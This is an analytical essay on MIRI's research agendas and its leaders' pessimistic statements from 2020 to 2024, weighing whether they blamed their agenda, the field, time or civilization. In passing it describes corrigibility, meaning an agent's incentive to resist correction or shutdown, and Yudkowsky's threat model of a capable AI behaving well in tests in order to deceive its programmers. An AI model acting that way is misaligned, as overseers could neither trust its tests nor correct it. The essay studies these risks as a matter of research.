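# What MIRI's pessimistic statements blamed: its research agenda, the alignment field, the time available or civilization

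## What was MIRI trying to do, and what can "it failed" mean?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the danger from artificial intelligence more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist and writer, founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The founders first wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what researchers now call alignment: making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, even when it is far more capable than they are. MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people who cared about such risks. Its main work became mathematical research in 2013, more engineering-heavy research in 2017, and policy and public communication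 in 2023.

Between 2020 and 2024, MIRI's leaders published a series of very pessimistic statements. They said that their main research push had largely failed, that most other alignment researchers were not working on what mattered, and that humanity would probably not survive superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual work. Many readers took these statements as an admission that MIRI had spent its years on the wrong research. Whether those readers were right depends on what the leaders thought had failed and what they blamed for it.

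Four people matter most here. Yudkowsky wrote the most pessimistic pieces. Nate Soares co-wrote MIRI's first research agenda and was its executive director in 2020. Malo Bourgon became chief executive in 2023. Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, often explained to outsiders what the others had meant. Their views are not a representative sample of views at MIRI. When Bensinger surveyed people in the field in about 2021, only five MIRI researchers answered, and their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe ranged from 66 to 98 per cent.

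### The two research programmes

MIRI announced its first technical agenda in December 2014. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) listed six supporting papers, each on a separate problem. In 2016 the organisation renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations", partly to distinguish it from a second agenda, about machine learning. In this literature, an agent is any system that chooses actions to pursue a goal.

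In the overview paper, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Soares and his colleague Benya Fallenstein started from the worry that testing is not enough. They described an experiment in which researchers set a genetic algorithm, a program that breeds designs by trial and selection, to make an oscillator. The program turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. Nobody had thought of that solution, and a far more capable search would find stranger ones. So to trust such a system outside the laboratory, a designer would need to understand why it should behave well, and that would first require an exact statement of the problem the system was solving.

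Soares and Fallenstein used chess as an analogy. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described the game as a search through a tree of moves and replies. No computer can build the whole tree, but once programmers had the idea, they knew what their practical shortcuts were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar foundations for general intelligence.

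One gap they identified was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory allows for ignorance of facts, but it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. If a statement φ implies a statement ψ, the theory requires P(φ) ≤ P(ψ), no matter how long the proof from φ to ψ is. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A reasoner could know the blueprint perfectly and still not know where the ball will come out, because it hasn't had time to work it out. All real reasoners are in this position, and there was no satisfactory account of what probabilities they should assign.

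Decision theory, the study of which choice is best, had a gap too. Suppose a player faces an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player who reasons only about physical causes treats the copy's move as fixed and concludes that defecting gains a point either way (3 instead of 2, or 1 instead of 0). But the copy runs the same program, so both make the same move, and the defector gets 1 when it would have got 2 by cooperating. Many philosophers would still defend defection. Soares and Fallenstein thought it a mistake, and asked how to state the right rule when the other player is not a perfect copy, such as the same algorithm written in another programming language, or an algorithm that behaves the same way only 98 per cent of the time.

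Another problem was self-trust. Suppose an AI that reasons within a formal system T is deciding whether to build a smarter successor that also reasons within T. Because the successor is smarter, the AI cannot work out everything it will do, and has to argue in general terms that whatever the successor proves is true. For that, T must prove "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ that might come up. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, T can prove that conditional only for statements it already proves, so it cannot prove it for every statement unless T is inconsistent and proves everything. Soares and Fallenstein called this the Löbian obstacle. Their agenda also covered corrigibility (designing an agent that has no incentive to resist correction or shutdown) and how a machine could learn what to value.

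By 2018 MIRI's researchers had regrouped most of this under the name embedded agency. Textbook models separate the agent from its environment, with a well-defined channel between them, but a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, is much smaller than that world, and has to reason about itself. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) included logical uncertainty under this heading, as one of the difficulties of modelling a world when there is no sharp boundary between it and the modeller. The regrouping also put more emphasis on the danger that parts of one system work against each other.

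Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described the aim of MIRI's theoretical work as "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". MIRI's best-known result was logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Soares wrote that working machine-learning researchers did not use it and that MIRI had never intended them to. He valued it because people had previously been unable to write down any such method and now could. By that standard, a shortage of applications does not count as failure, but the standard also makes success hard for anyone else to see. Soares admitted that the case for deconfusion rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

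The second programme began in 2017. Modern AI developers train their systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a huge set of numbers a little at a time until the system's outputs score well. Nobody has to understand the finished system. Soares thought that systems trained this way would stay too opaque to align. He compared gradient descent with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who use birth control. MIRI's staff therefore looked for a different basis for optimisation that would be transparent from the start and as broadly useful as gradient descent. They wrote software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell, and recruited engineers, whereas they had previously needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

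MIRI also kept most of the results private. Soares gave several reasons, including that a real insight into alignable optimisation might speed up dangerous AI, and that researchers had reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private. As a result, outsiders know this research almost entirely from general descriptions of its aims.

MIRI continued its work on embedded agency while putting more of its effort into the newer programme, and Soares told readers that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new directions either. Both programmes aimed to make people less confused about intelligence, on the premise that this was necessary before they could align it. If that premise is wrong, it undermines both programmes, but a flaw in the particular plan to replace gradient descent would be little evidence against the older theory.

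### The statements

MIRI (2020) first reported the failure in an end-of-year strategy update that also covered its budget and moving staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. The next document is a much less formal online chat from September 2021, in which Yudkowsky answered questions from invited guests, most of them anonymous. MIRI published an edited transcript that November.

Yudkowsky followed it with two long posts in 2022. The first, published on April Fools' Day, had a title announcing "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Bensinger explained soon afterwards, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that the title was a joke but the pessimism was sincere. In a reply titled *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reader summarised the post's central claim as that alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a workable plan. The second post, "AGI Ruin: A List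 of Lethalities", came out in June. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

In 2023 Yudkowsky addressed a wider audience, governments and the general public, in the TIME magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. That year Bensinger also set out his own shorter case in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. In 2024 Bourgon described MIRI's change of strategy in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

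| Date | Statement | What its author said |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Strategy update from MIRI | Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about, begun in 2017, had "largely failed". |
| November 2021 | Chat transcript from MIRI | Yudkowsky called the situation grim and saw no way out through hard work alone. |
| April 2022 | "Death With Dignity" post | Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would very probably not survive, and urged readers to improve the odds anyway. |
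| June 2022 | "AGI Ruin" | Yudkowsky listed reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, with the stress on open technical problems. |
| March 2023 | *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* | Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. |
| April 2023 | Post from MIRI | Bensinger gave ten basic reasons for expecting disaster. |
| January 2024 | *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* | Bourgon announced that policy and communications would probably rank above research. |

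### Six claims inside "it failed"

In December 2020, "it" was a research project inside one organisation. In most of the later statements, what was going wrong was humanity's attempt to prepare for superintelligence. Whatever caused the project to fail need not be what endangers everyone. In either case, "it failed" could be any of six claims. Each comes with a thought experiment, which involves changing one thing, keeping the rest the same, and considering whether the result would have been different.

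Agenda failure is the claim that a research programme addressed the wrong questions or rested on a flawed theory. MIRI's agenda was at fault if MIRI would have got much further with a different one and the same people, money and time. Execution failure is the claim that the questions were sound but the staff went about answering them badly, perhaps by hiring the wrong people or writing software that never really tested the idea. The test is then whether MIRI would have got much further with the same agenda if it had carried out the work differently. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because either can leave very few results, and secrecy leaves even less evidence to judge by.

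Problem hardness is the claim that the problem is too hard for the available people to solve by any known route. This is weaker than claiming that the problem has no solution. The natural way to test the claim is to put more capable researchers on the problem. Yudkowsky considered something close to this test in the 2021 chat, when he discussed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher outside MIRI. He said that Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that with another ten people like Christiano "something might go right".

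That remark also bears on field failure, the claim that alignment researchers as a group mostly work on things that will not help with superintelligence. Yudkowsky was praising Christiano for attempting foundational work at all, which has as much to do with the choice of problem as with talent. We can test for field failure by asking what would have happened if the same researchers, with the same ability, had picked better problems. Anyone who claims field failure is calling some research misguided, but mainly research done by other people.

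Time shortage is the claim that progress is too slow to finish before AGI arrives, and the test is whether more years would solve the problem. Bensinger wrote in 2023 that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away. Later in the same post, he wrote that if researchers had to stick to fairly concrete lines of work on today's opaque networks, he saw no obvious path, even with unlimited time, to certain necessary abilities, such as checking what a powerful system is really thinking about. He thought unlimited time would be enough if they could keep thinking until they found a solution. So on his view extra years help researchers who are free to change direction, and the time test can't be fully separated from the agenda test.

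Civilizational inadequacy is Yudkowsky's term for a society's systematic failure to do what its problems plainly require. Blaming a failure on it implies that a saner society would have succeeded, so the judgment depends on how much saner a society one imagines. In 2021, one of the anonymous guests asked Yudkowsky whether his outlook came mainly from technical or from social difficulties. He replied that the difficulties were technical, because even in a vastly better social situation, a handful of cooperating projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI a few months or years later. The guest objected that this sounded like a large failure of coordination. Yudkowsky answered that he had not been considering a humanity with a "collective telepathic hivemind", and that relative to any remotely plausible level of coordination the problem was technical.

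I find it hard to say that either of them was wrong.

They disagreed about how far the imagined society may differ from the real one. The cause of the failure is society if the imagined one can shut down its computer industry by common consent, as in Yudkowsky's fiction, but technical if it can be only modestly better than ours. The other tests have the same weakness, because almost any failure looks like a shortage of time or genius if the test imagines adding enough of either.

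Several of the six claims can be true together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that solving alignment takes 600 researcher-years of useful work, that the field manages 20 a year, and that AGI is 15 years off. The field will have done only 300 when AGI arrives. It would have done enough if it had had twice as many years, if its researchers had worked twice as fast, if it had moved enough people off useless projects to double its useful work, or if society had delayed AGI until 30 years had passed. Hardness, field failure, time shortage and civilizational inadequacy all pass their tests in this example, even though nobody doing the useful work asked a wrong question.

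The tests can also miss a real fault. Suppose an agenda rested on a flawed theory and there was also too little time for any agenda to succeed. A better agenda alone would not have succeeded, and neither would the flawed one with more years. Each test would come out negative, although both faults are real. So an agenda can still be at fault even if no other agenda would have worked. Someone still has to examine whether answers to its questions would have helped, as critics outside MIRI have done.

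Of the six, only agenda failure means that MIRI's own research was misguided. Soares left that possibility open in 2020, along with execution failure and problem hardness.

### A bad outcome and a bad choice

A programme can miss its goal and still have been reasonable to try, so judging MIRI's choice means considering the odds, the stakes and the alternatives at the time. MIRI's leaders did not expect easy success. In 2014 Soares reportedly gave only a 5 per cent chance that programmers would build sufficient safeguards into advanced AI, and in 2018 he described MIRI's goal as "difficult, but possible". Still, he wrote that some at MIRI hoped the new research might eventually open ways to attack the whole list of basic alignment problems. He also wrote that he, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and a number of other safety researchers thought MIRI's work had a significant chance of improving humanity's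 odds of survival.

How much we can learn from a failure depends on how likely success was to begin with. Suppose an observer starts at even odds on whether a programme is sound. If sound programmes succeed one time in ten and unsound ones never do, then after a failure the observer should still think there is a 47 per cent chance that the programme was sound (0.45 divided by 0.95). If sound programmes succeed nine times in ten, that chance should fall to 9 per cent (0.05 divided by 0.55). When success was unlikely from the start, then, failure alone is poor evidence of whether anyone chose well or badly, and a defender of MIRI needs to do more than point to the long odds.

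Some evidence from the time counts against MIRI's judgement. Soares wrote in November 2018 that none of his colleagues expected the new research to die soon, and about two years later he reported that it had largely failed. The people who knew the work best had made a poor forecast. This does not settle whether the research was a bad bet, since they might have made the same bet even if they had thought success less likely.

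The two programmes should also be judged separately, because MIRI chose them in different circumstances. In 2014 there were no working designs for smarter-than-human systems, and Soares and Fallenstein argued that most of the practical work of alignment could not begin without them. They picked problems that would arise with almost any advanced system, that few others were studying, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI to solve. By 2018, what Soares called the deep learning revolution was under way. He said that many at MIRI were somewhat alarmed by the speed of progress, and he accepted that existing techniques might already be close to AGI. MIRI therefore made a deliberate choice to look for an alternative to gradient descent, the leading method.

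Whether that was a sensible bet depends mostly on the disputed question of whether anyone can align a system produced by gradient descent. Researchers who think so favour prosaic alignment, which is work that assumes developers will build AGI with roughly today's methods. If they are right, MIRI passed over a better approach that was already known. Soares argued in 2018 that even major progress in making such systems more robust would leave them too opaque to align. On that view, looking for new foundations was worth more than making steady progress on the old ones, even though the search was unlikely to succeed.

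## Which research did MIRI say had failed in December 2020, and why?

In MIRI's December 2020 annual report to supporters, Soares wrote that the unpublished research he personally had been most excited about had "largely failed". That research aimed to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent. Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, wrote the report and included Soares's four-paragraph statement.

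The project was only part of the programme that MIRI began in 2017. In November 2018, Soares described three themes in that programme. One was a new basis for optimisation. Another was to find parts of thinking that people could follow as thinking, without going back to the hand-written rules of early AI. The third was to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer environment. The phrase "largely failed" strictly applies only to the one project. Bourgon judged the 2017 directions as a group more mildly, reporting limited progress, and MIRI told newsletter readers that it was scaling them back.

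MIRI hoped this research would help developers choose which kind of AI to build. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) argued that to reach a good long-term future, humanity would first have to get through the period in which somebody might build a catastrophic AI. MIRI thought the most likely way to do so was for a careful, well-protected project to build an aligned AGI with only the abilities needed to end that period. To do this safely, the developers would have to understand how each part of their system solved problems, so they would need to choose a kind of AI that people can understand. MIRI did not expect that most kinds of AI could be aligned after the fact without delays of several years.

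New foundations would therefore be of little use if they came after the first AGI. Soares also did not expect them to be as fast or as easy to use as existing machine learning. A developer in a hurry would have had little reason to adopt them, so the plan needed one willing to be slower.

### What Soares meant by failure

Soares said the project had failed in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. A project can fail by this standard and still have some chance of working, and Bourgon wrote that some of the staff were trying to rescue the research. Others were moving to different experiments, and some were leaving MIRI because the new direction no longer suited their skills. Bourgon argued for the change because trying to rescue the research took time away from looking for a better plan.

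Still, the judgement was harsher than this definition suggests, because MIRI had not found a better project to move to. Soares wrote that he and his colleagues were regrouping and looking for plans that might work. Bourgon wrote that MIRI might house a variety of approaches, commit to a new one after a period of exploration, or carry some of the old ideas forward in another form. If Soares and Yudkowsky preferred an open-ended search to the work they already had, they must have had very little hope left in that work.

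MIRI had been much more hopeful a year earlier. In December 2019, MIRI (2019) told donors that its research team would soon have 20 members and that it expected to add about ten more people by the end of 2021. Soares reported that progress had been slower than expected but steady. He based this mostly on feeling less confused each week. For example, he and his colleagues would realise that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed to have spent so much time clearing up his own confusions, but he expected exciting results on the central obstacles "reasonably soon".

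The research did not produce those results, and Bourgon wrote that senior staff had grown more pessimistic after taking it further. The pandemic may have sped up the decision. Many of the researchers had spent 2020 living and working together in fairly rural places. Bourgon reported that they ran more experiments on the questions most likely to change their minds, and so changed direction more often. Giving up the 2017 directions was the biggest of these changes.

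MIRI had not promised success. When it announced its plans to expand in 2017, it warned donors that most things people try in an experiment don't work. But the statements of 2018 and 2019 were more confident, and a donor who read them in order would have had good reason to be surprised by the outcome.

### Three possible causes and a deadline

Soares said he was uncertain between three possible causes: "implementation failures on our part", the inherent difficulty of the domain, and flaws in the underlying theory. In this report's terms, these are execution failure, problem hardness and agenda failure.

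For this project, execution failure might mean that the idea was workable but the staff built the wrong software or tackled the problems in a bad order. Problem hardness might mean that transparent foundations exist but a team of about 20 could not find them in under four years. A third, more damaging possibility is that no method can be both as broadly useful as gradient descent and as transparent as MIRI wanted, or that MIRI's particular ideas could never have led to one. In that case, better programmers and management would not have helped.

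Bourgon wrote that many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought someone might save the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in how MIRI had approached them. They therefore probably didn't think the theory had been refuted. But people who have spent years on an idea usually find it easier to doubt the execution than the idea, so their remaining hope is weak evidence that the theory was sound.

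MIRI (2020) also posted a short summary of the update on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. The summary quoted the words "largely failed" and Soares's definition of them, then left out his three possible causes and skipped to the sentence about regrouping. A reader of the summary could easily miss that Soares had left the cause open.

Soares said time pressure was also part of the reason he and Yudkowsky had lost hope. He felt the work was moving too slowly, given how far off AGI might be and how hard alignment seemed. He argued that if research is slow enough, researchers are better off switching to something with a real chance of putting the first AGI systems on alignable foundations.

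The other three reasons, bad execution, a hard problem and a flawed theory, could each explain why the work was slow. The deadline explains why MIRI counted slow progress as failure, since a mathematician without a deadline might have been quite happy with the same pace.

The deadline was also not new. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* had already told supporters that its senior staff thought an early AGI more likely than before, though their combined estimate still left a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built one by 2035. In December 2020 Soares reported that the research was too slow for a deadline he had known about for years, and he did not say that his estimate had changed again. The shortage of time therefore does not excuse the agenda, since work on a flawed theory is also slow and would still be slow with a later deadline.

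Bensinger later put more weight on the slow pace of the research. In a forum comment, he wrote that MIRI had gone "all-in" on its research directions of 2017 to 2020 and had concluded in late 2020 that they were progressing too slowly to offer significant hope, though he thought they might still offer a tiny scrap of it. In another comment, he wrote that, as he understood Soares and Yudkowsky, they thought MIRI's research was producing results, but too slowly to be part of what would save humanity. He added that neither man had reviewed his wording.

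Bensinger's account agrees with what Soares wrote about the deadline, but it is more reassuring. Someone who read only Bensinger might think that MIRI had been pursuing a promising approach and had run out of time, whereas Soares allowed that the theory itself might be wrong.

### Why the failure did not improve MIRI's opinion of its rivals

Bourgon wrote that MIRI's research leaders remained quite pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen, even though their own approach had failed. He said that whatever they did next was unlikely to resemble the directions popular elsewhere.

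This is consistent, because MIRI's leaders had separate objections to the rival proposals, and the failure of their own project did not resolve any of them.

The failure should still have affected how far other people trusted Soares and Yudkowsky's judgement. They had been wrong about the prospects of research they knew intimately, and they were now asking readers to accept their view of research they knew less well. A defender could reply that they had been too optimistic, so if they were making the same mistake about their rivals' research, its prospects were even worse than they said. But people can easily be too generous to their own ideas and too hard on everybody else's, which would explain the failure just as well.

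MIRI was also more varied than its leaders' opinions suggest. One highlight of 2020 was a paper by MIRI researcher Evan Hubinger that compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI. He described them as the leading proposals in prosaic alignment.

### Was agent foundations included?

The update also covered research that MIRI was pleased with, and Bourgon named two pieces of public work as the most interesting of the year. Cartesian frames, by MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, is a framework in which the line between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a way to model reasoning when the hypotheses the reasoner can consider may all be false.

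Both belong with the older theoretical work, which MIRI had never stopped. When a forum reader took the update to mean that MIRI was giving up on its approach to agent foundations, Bensinger replied that MIRI was scaling back the new research directions, not the projects linked to agent foundations. The reader said he had meant any research into the foundations of agency. In that loose sense he had a point, since the abandoned project was foundational research too. But Soares had declared that project a failure, not the agenda MIRI set out in 2014.

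A critic could still argue that if MIRI moved much of its effort away from agent foundations in 2017, perhaps it had already judged the older agenda a failure without announcing it.

MIRI's statements from the time mostly count against this. In December 2017, it announced that it would explore new directions while continuing to push on agent foundations. It said it had wanted since 2015 to make this change once it could support a larger team. In November 2018, Soares called the older problems a major focus. They were still a priority in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019).

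MIRI did cut back its second agenda, which was about machine learning. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), the staff still thought the agenda's problems were highly important but had found them less obviously tractable than their other work. The researchers on that agenda moved to other projects.

The same review included ratings of the public work on agent foundations, from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizeable progress). Soares had made the forecasts in March 2017, and MIRI later adjusted them to fit new category names.

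| Area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 | Result for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| How an agent models a world that contains it | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| How an agent can safely delegate to another | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

MIRI rated its own work, so these numbers are weak evidence of the work's quality but better evidence of what MIRI thought of it. MIRI reported that the older agenda had met its forecasts in two areas and far exceeded them in the third, which would be surprising if MIRI had quietly given up on that agenda.

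But the forecasts also show that Soares expected less from it than before. He based them on how many hours researchers would spend on each area and how easy he thought progress would be. He therefore expected a slowdown partly because people were being moved away and partly because he thought the problems were hard.

In 2018, Soares wrote that the new work gave researchers more guidance about what to try next than the older agenda did. MIRI could therefore relax its demand that recruits share its taste in problems almost exactly. This mattered because MIRI had raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the previous year's total. Extra money was hard to convert into extra results in agent foundations because so few people could do the work.

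MIRI therefore changed direction in 2017 because it had decided that the older agenda was hard to speed up, a serious problem when working to a deadline, and not because it thought the agenda asked the wrong questions. The new research grew out of the old. Fallenstein had started a predecessor of it around 2015, before MIRI revised its timelines, and Soares called the new research "quite contiguous" with agent foundations. He said that while working on it he came across a solution to the original version of the older agenda's self-trust problem, known as the tiling agents problem.

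The shift raises a different doubt, about whether the new programme could succeed in time. MIRI gave shorter timelines as a reason for changing its priorities in 2017, and said they made AGI more likely to resemble existing machine learning. Yet it then reduced its machine-learning agenda and looked for a replacement for gradient descent, although shorter timelines left less time to replace the method that everyone used. Soares accepted part of this in 2018, when he wrote that if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. He wanted a replacement because he thought such systems were too opaque to align, but that gives no reason to think one would arrive in time. This is some evidence for agenda failure in the new programme, which is the one MIRI gave up.

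Bensinger's correction concerned only the December 2020 update. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon described MIRI's support for both programmes in 2021 and 2022 as "smaller-scale". Bensinger's later comment about slow results covered MIRI's current and past research in general. By then, Soares and Yudkowsky thought agent foundations was too slow as well.

### What outsiders cannot check

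MIRI has kept most of the 2017 research private, so outsiders can't work out which of Soares's three causes was right. They have only a few paragraphs by people who were themselves unsure. To identify the cause, they would need to see the theory, the software written to test it and the experiments that went badly. This evidence would point to bad execution if the code never properly tested the idea, and to the theory if the idea kept failing good tests.

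Outsiders also cannot tell whether the steady progress of 2019 was real. Soares's main evidence was a feeling of growing clarity. That feeling may have been accurate, since researchers can understand a subject better and better and still be far from a useful result, or it may have been a mistake that a sceptical reader would have caught. In 2018 Soares had listed the loss of scientific feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere among the drawbacks of secrecy, but he still expected the policy to speed up research overall. If he was wrong, secrecy was one of the execution failures, but no public record shows whether he was.

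Before the project failed, MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported that several donors either disagreed with the policy or felt they lacked the information to compare MIRI with other places to give.

Critics suggested that MIRI may have stayed silent because it had nothing worth publishing. Its defenders pointed to logical induction. MIRI reportedly took almost six months to decide whether that result was safe to release, and it did so before it had any failed project to hide. This is a good reason to believe that the caution was sincere, but it doesn't show whether the later work was any good. Even the solution to the tiling agents problem came with only a promise of a paper, which Soares said would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

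Secrecy also makes future research harder, because anyone looking for an alternative to gradient descent has to start without knowing where MIRI got stuck, and may spend years getting stuck in the same place.

Most of what has come out since is personal testimony. During MIRI's fundraiser five years later (MIRI, 2025), one employee gave a personal view of its past projects in the online discussion. The employee called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and thought a large, speculative research push had been absolutely the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee also thought MIRI's staff were fairly good at estimating their chances of success, which is hard to reconcile with Soares's predictions in 2018 and 2019. But the employee dated the failed push to 2020 and 2021, so an outsider cannot be sure it was the research Soares had written about.

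## Did MIRI's leaders call the problem unsolvable, or too hard for the people and time available?

MIRI's leaders thought alignment was too hard for the people and time available. Yudkowsky explicitly denied that it was impossible, but some of his writing could reasonably be read as saying it was. In his "Death With Dignity" post of April 2022, he called survival unattainable and wrote that doubling humanity's chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%". Two months later he stated the claim much more carefully.

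### A textbook from the future

Near the start of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote, "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He thought that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that work reliably in practice, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

Yudkowsky compared this with an episode in the history of neural networks. A network passes numbers through layers of simple units, each of which applies a fixed function. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that carries the training signal badly through many layers. The ReLU, which just turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged, works much better. The field still took decades to discover it and establish that it worked. Yudkowsky expected the builders of the first dangerous AI to have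 only the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

So the solution might be short and easy to apply but hard to find. Yudkowsky added that "merely human science and engineering" could overcome every difficulty on his list if people had 100 years and unlimited retries.

He said he would accept a powerful AGI that did some huge and useful task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty lay in getting from almost certain extinction to a real chance that anyone would survive. This makes his claim that the problem was too hard much more alarming than it would have been if he had demanded a mathematical proof of safety.

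### One chance to get it right

Scientists usually learn from failed experiments, but nobody could learn from an unaligned superintelligence that killed everyone. Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from this. Developers can practise on weaker systems first, but he did not expect what they learned to carry over reliably to a superintelligence.

One of his reasons was that nobody can train an AI by letting it do lethal things and then penalizing it. Training has to happen while the AI is too weak to do much harm, and its good behaviour then has to survive large changes in its abilities and circumstances. Some problems may not appear in weak systems at all. For example, a sufficiently capable AI might behave well in order to deceive its programmers. If we guess that deception comes about midway in the order in which problems appear as systems become more capable, then about half the problems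 will first appear after it, when good behaviour in a test is no longer good evidence.

Researchers could try to produce these problems early, under safe conditions. Yudkowsky agreed that this would help if they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked on far more capable systems. He doubted they could do all three.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that waiting until everyone is ready would not solve the problem, because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He estimated that two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. If all the powerful developers held back together, he argued, they would only delay the deadline, unless hardware and software progress stopped completely worldwide. He also thought that building a weak, safe AI would not help, because somebody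 else would then build a strong one.

Yudkowsky thought that a deadline would be extremely dangerous for humanity even with unlimited safe retries, and that having only one try would be extremely dangerous even with unlimited time. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On AGI Ruin*, a response in his newsletter, that the two constraints together turn a very difficult but potentially solvable problem into an all but impossible one. He found this plausible but was not at all confident in it.

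Yudkowsky's claim that researchers get only one try means he was calling the problem hard as well as saying that time was short. A later deadline would give them more years to prepare, but it wouldn't give them a second try.

### "Too hard for us"

In the "Death With Dignity" post, Yudkowsky also wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and at least knew that it hadn't. He did not regret the attempt, because before anyone tried, it was not certain that the real problems "would be too hard for us". He thought somebody had to make a serious effort in case that was enough to solve them.

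Here he blamed the difficulty of the problem relative to the abilities of the people working on it, not the choice of research. He asked whether MIRI should instead have picked easy, irrelevant problems and created an illusion of progress. But MIRI could also have attacked the same hard problems in a different way. So his argument is a reasonable defence of working on the hard problems, but it does little to defend MIRI's particular approach.

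He also recalled that he had worked hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed around 50 per cent. So he had not started out assuming that nobody could solve the problem, and became nearly certain of failure only later.

Readers had already argued about this distinction in November 2021, in the online discussion of Yudkowsky's chat. One researcher complained that almost nobody outside MIRI's core thought prosaic alignment was impossible. Another reader replied that Yudkowsky was saying it almost certainly wouldn't happen, because humans are bad at things, not that it was impossible. A third commenter agreed and distinguished "impossible", a claim about theory, from "doomed". The commenter used "doomed" for a combined judgement of how hard the problem is and how likely people are to solve it before somebody builds AGI.

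"Doomed" describes what Yudkowsky believed better than "impossible", though one of his remarks in MIRI's chat transcript, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, sounds more like "impossible". He said that people were waiting on a miracle "for alignment to be possible at all", even if the first developer of AGI kept the technology from spreading and had two years to work on it. But he had explained earlier in the chat that by a miracle he meant something that violated his picture of the situation, such as an unexpected discovery. He added that even after a miracle, developers would need some minimum amount of time to use it.

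The clearest evidence that MIRI's leaders blamed a lack of ability is a footnote in its January 2024 strategy update. MIRI reported there that Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance their own intelligence first, for example through uploading (running a copy of a human mind on a computer), so that the smarter people who resulted could work out alignment. Others at MIRI had different levels of hope about alignment research.

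Soares had also proposed that AI researchers work on human enhancement instead of building AGI from scratch. One attraction was that enhancement has far lower risks and its success is much easier to recognise, whereas regulators may find it very hard to tell when AI research has become safe enough to continue.

The footnote seems to go further than Yudkowsky did in 2022, when he thought ordinary human science could succeed with a century and unlimited retries. The two views are compatible, since greater ability could make up for the lack of retries.

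But enhancement takes time too. One reader commenting on the update argued that uploading and other serious forms of enhancement were probably many decades away, while extremely dangerous AI was probably only a few years away. Selecting embryos for intelligence would take several generations. If so, the plan depends on governments holding AI back for a long time, which MIRI was by then asking them to do.

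The footnote also does not clear MIRI's own agenda, which could be at fault even if no other would have worked.

### How much would more time have helped?

In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI. According to MIRI, their median answer was 9 years and their mean was 14.6. One answer of 52 years raised the mean a lot. If ten people had answered, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 10.4 years.

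Soares had allowed for later dates in 2021, when he put the chance of AGI by 2070 at about 85 per cent. He wrote that he would not be very shocked to learn that some group was close to building AGI. He thought that news might not come for 10 or 20 years, but could also come in two.

These deadlines are short, but MIRI's leaders did not think a modest delay would save anyone. When a guest in the 2021 chat suggested stirring up public fear of AI research, Yudkowsky asked what use a delay of three months, or even two years, would be if everybody died at the end. In *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, Bensinger (2023) wrote that a public panic might, optimistically, gain humanity 5 years, and that 20 would be amazing. But he would still very much expect catastrophe if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035.

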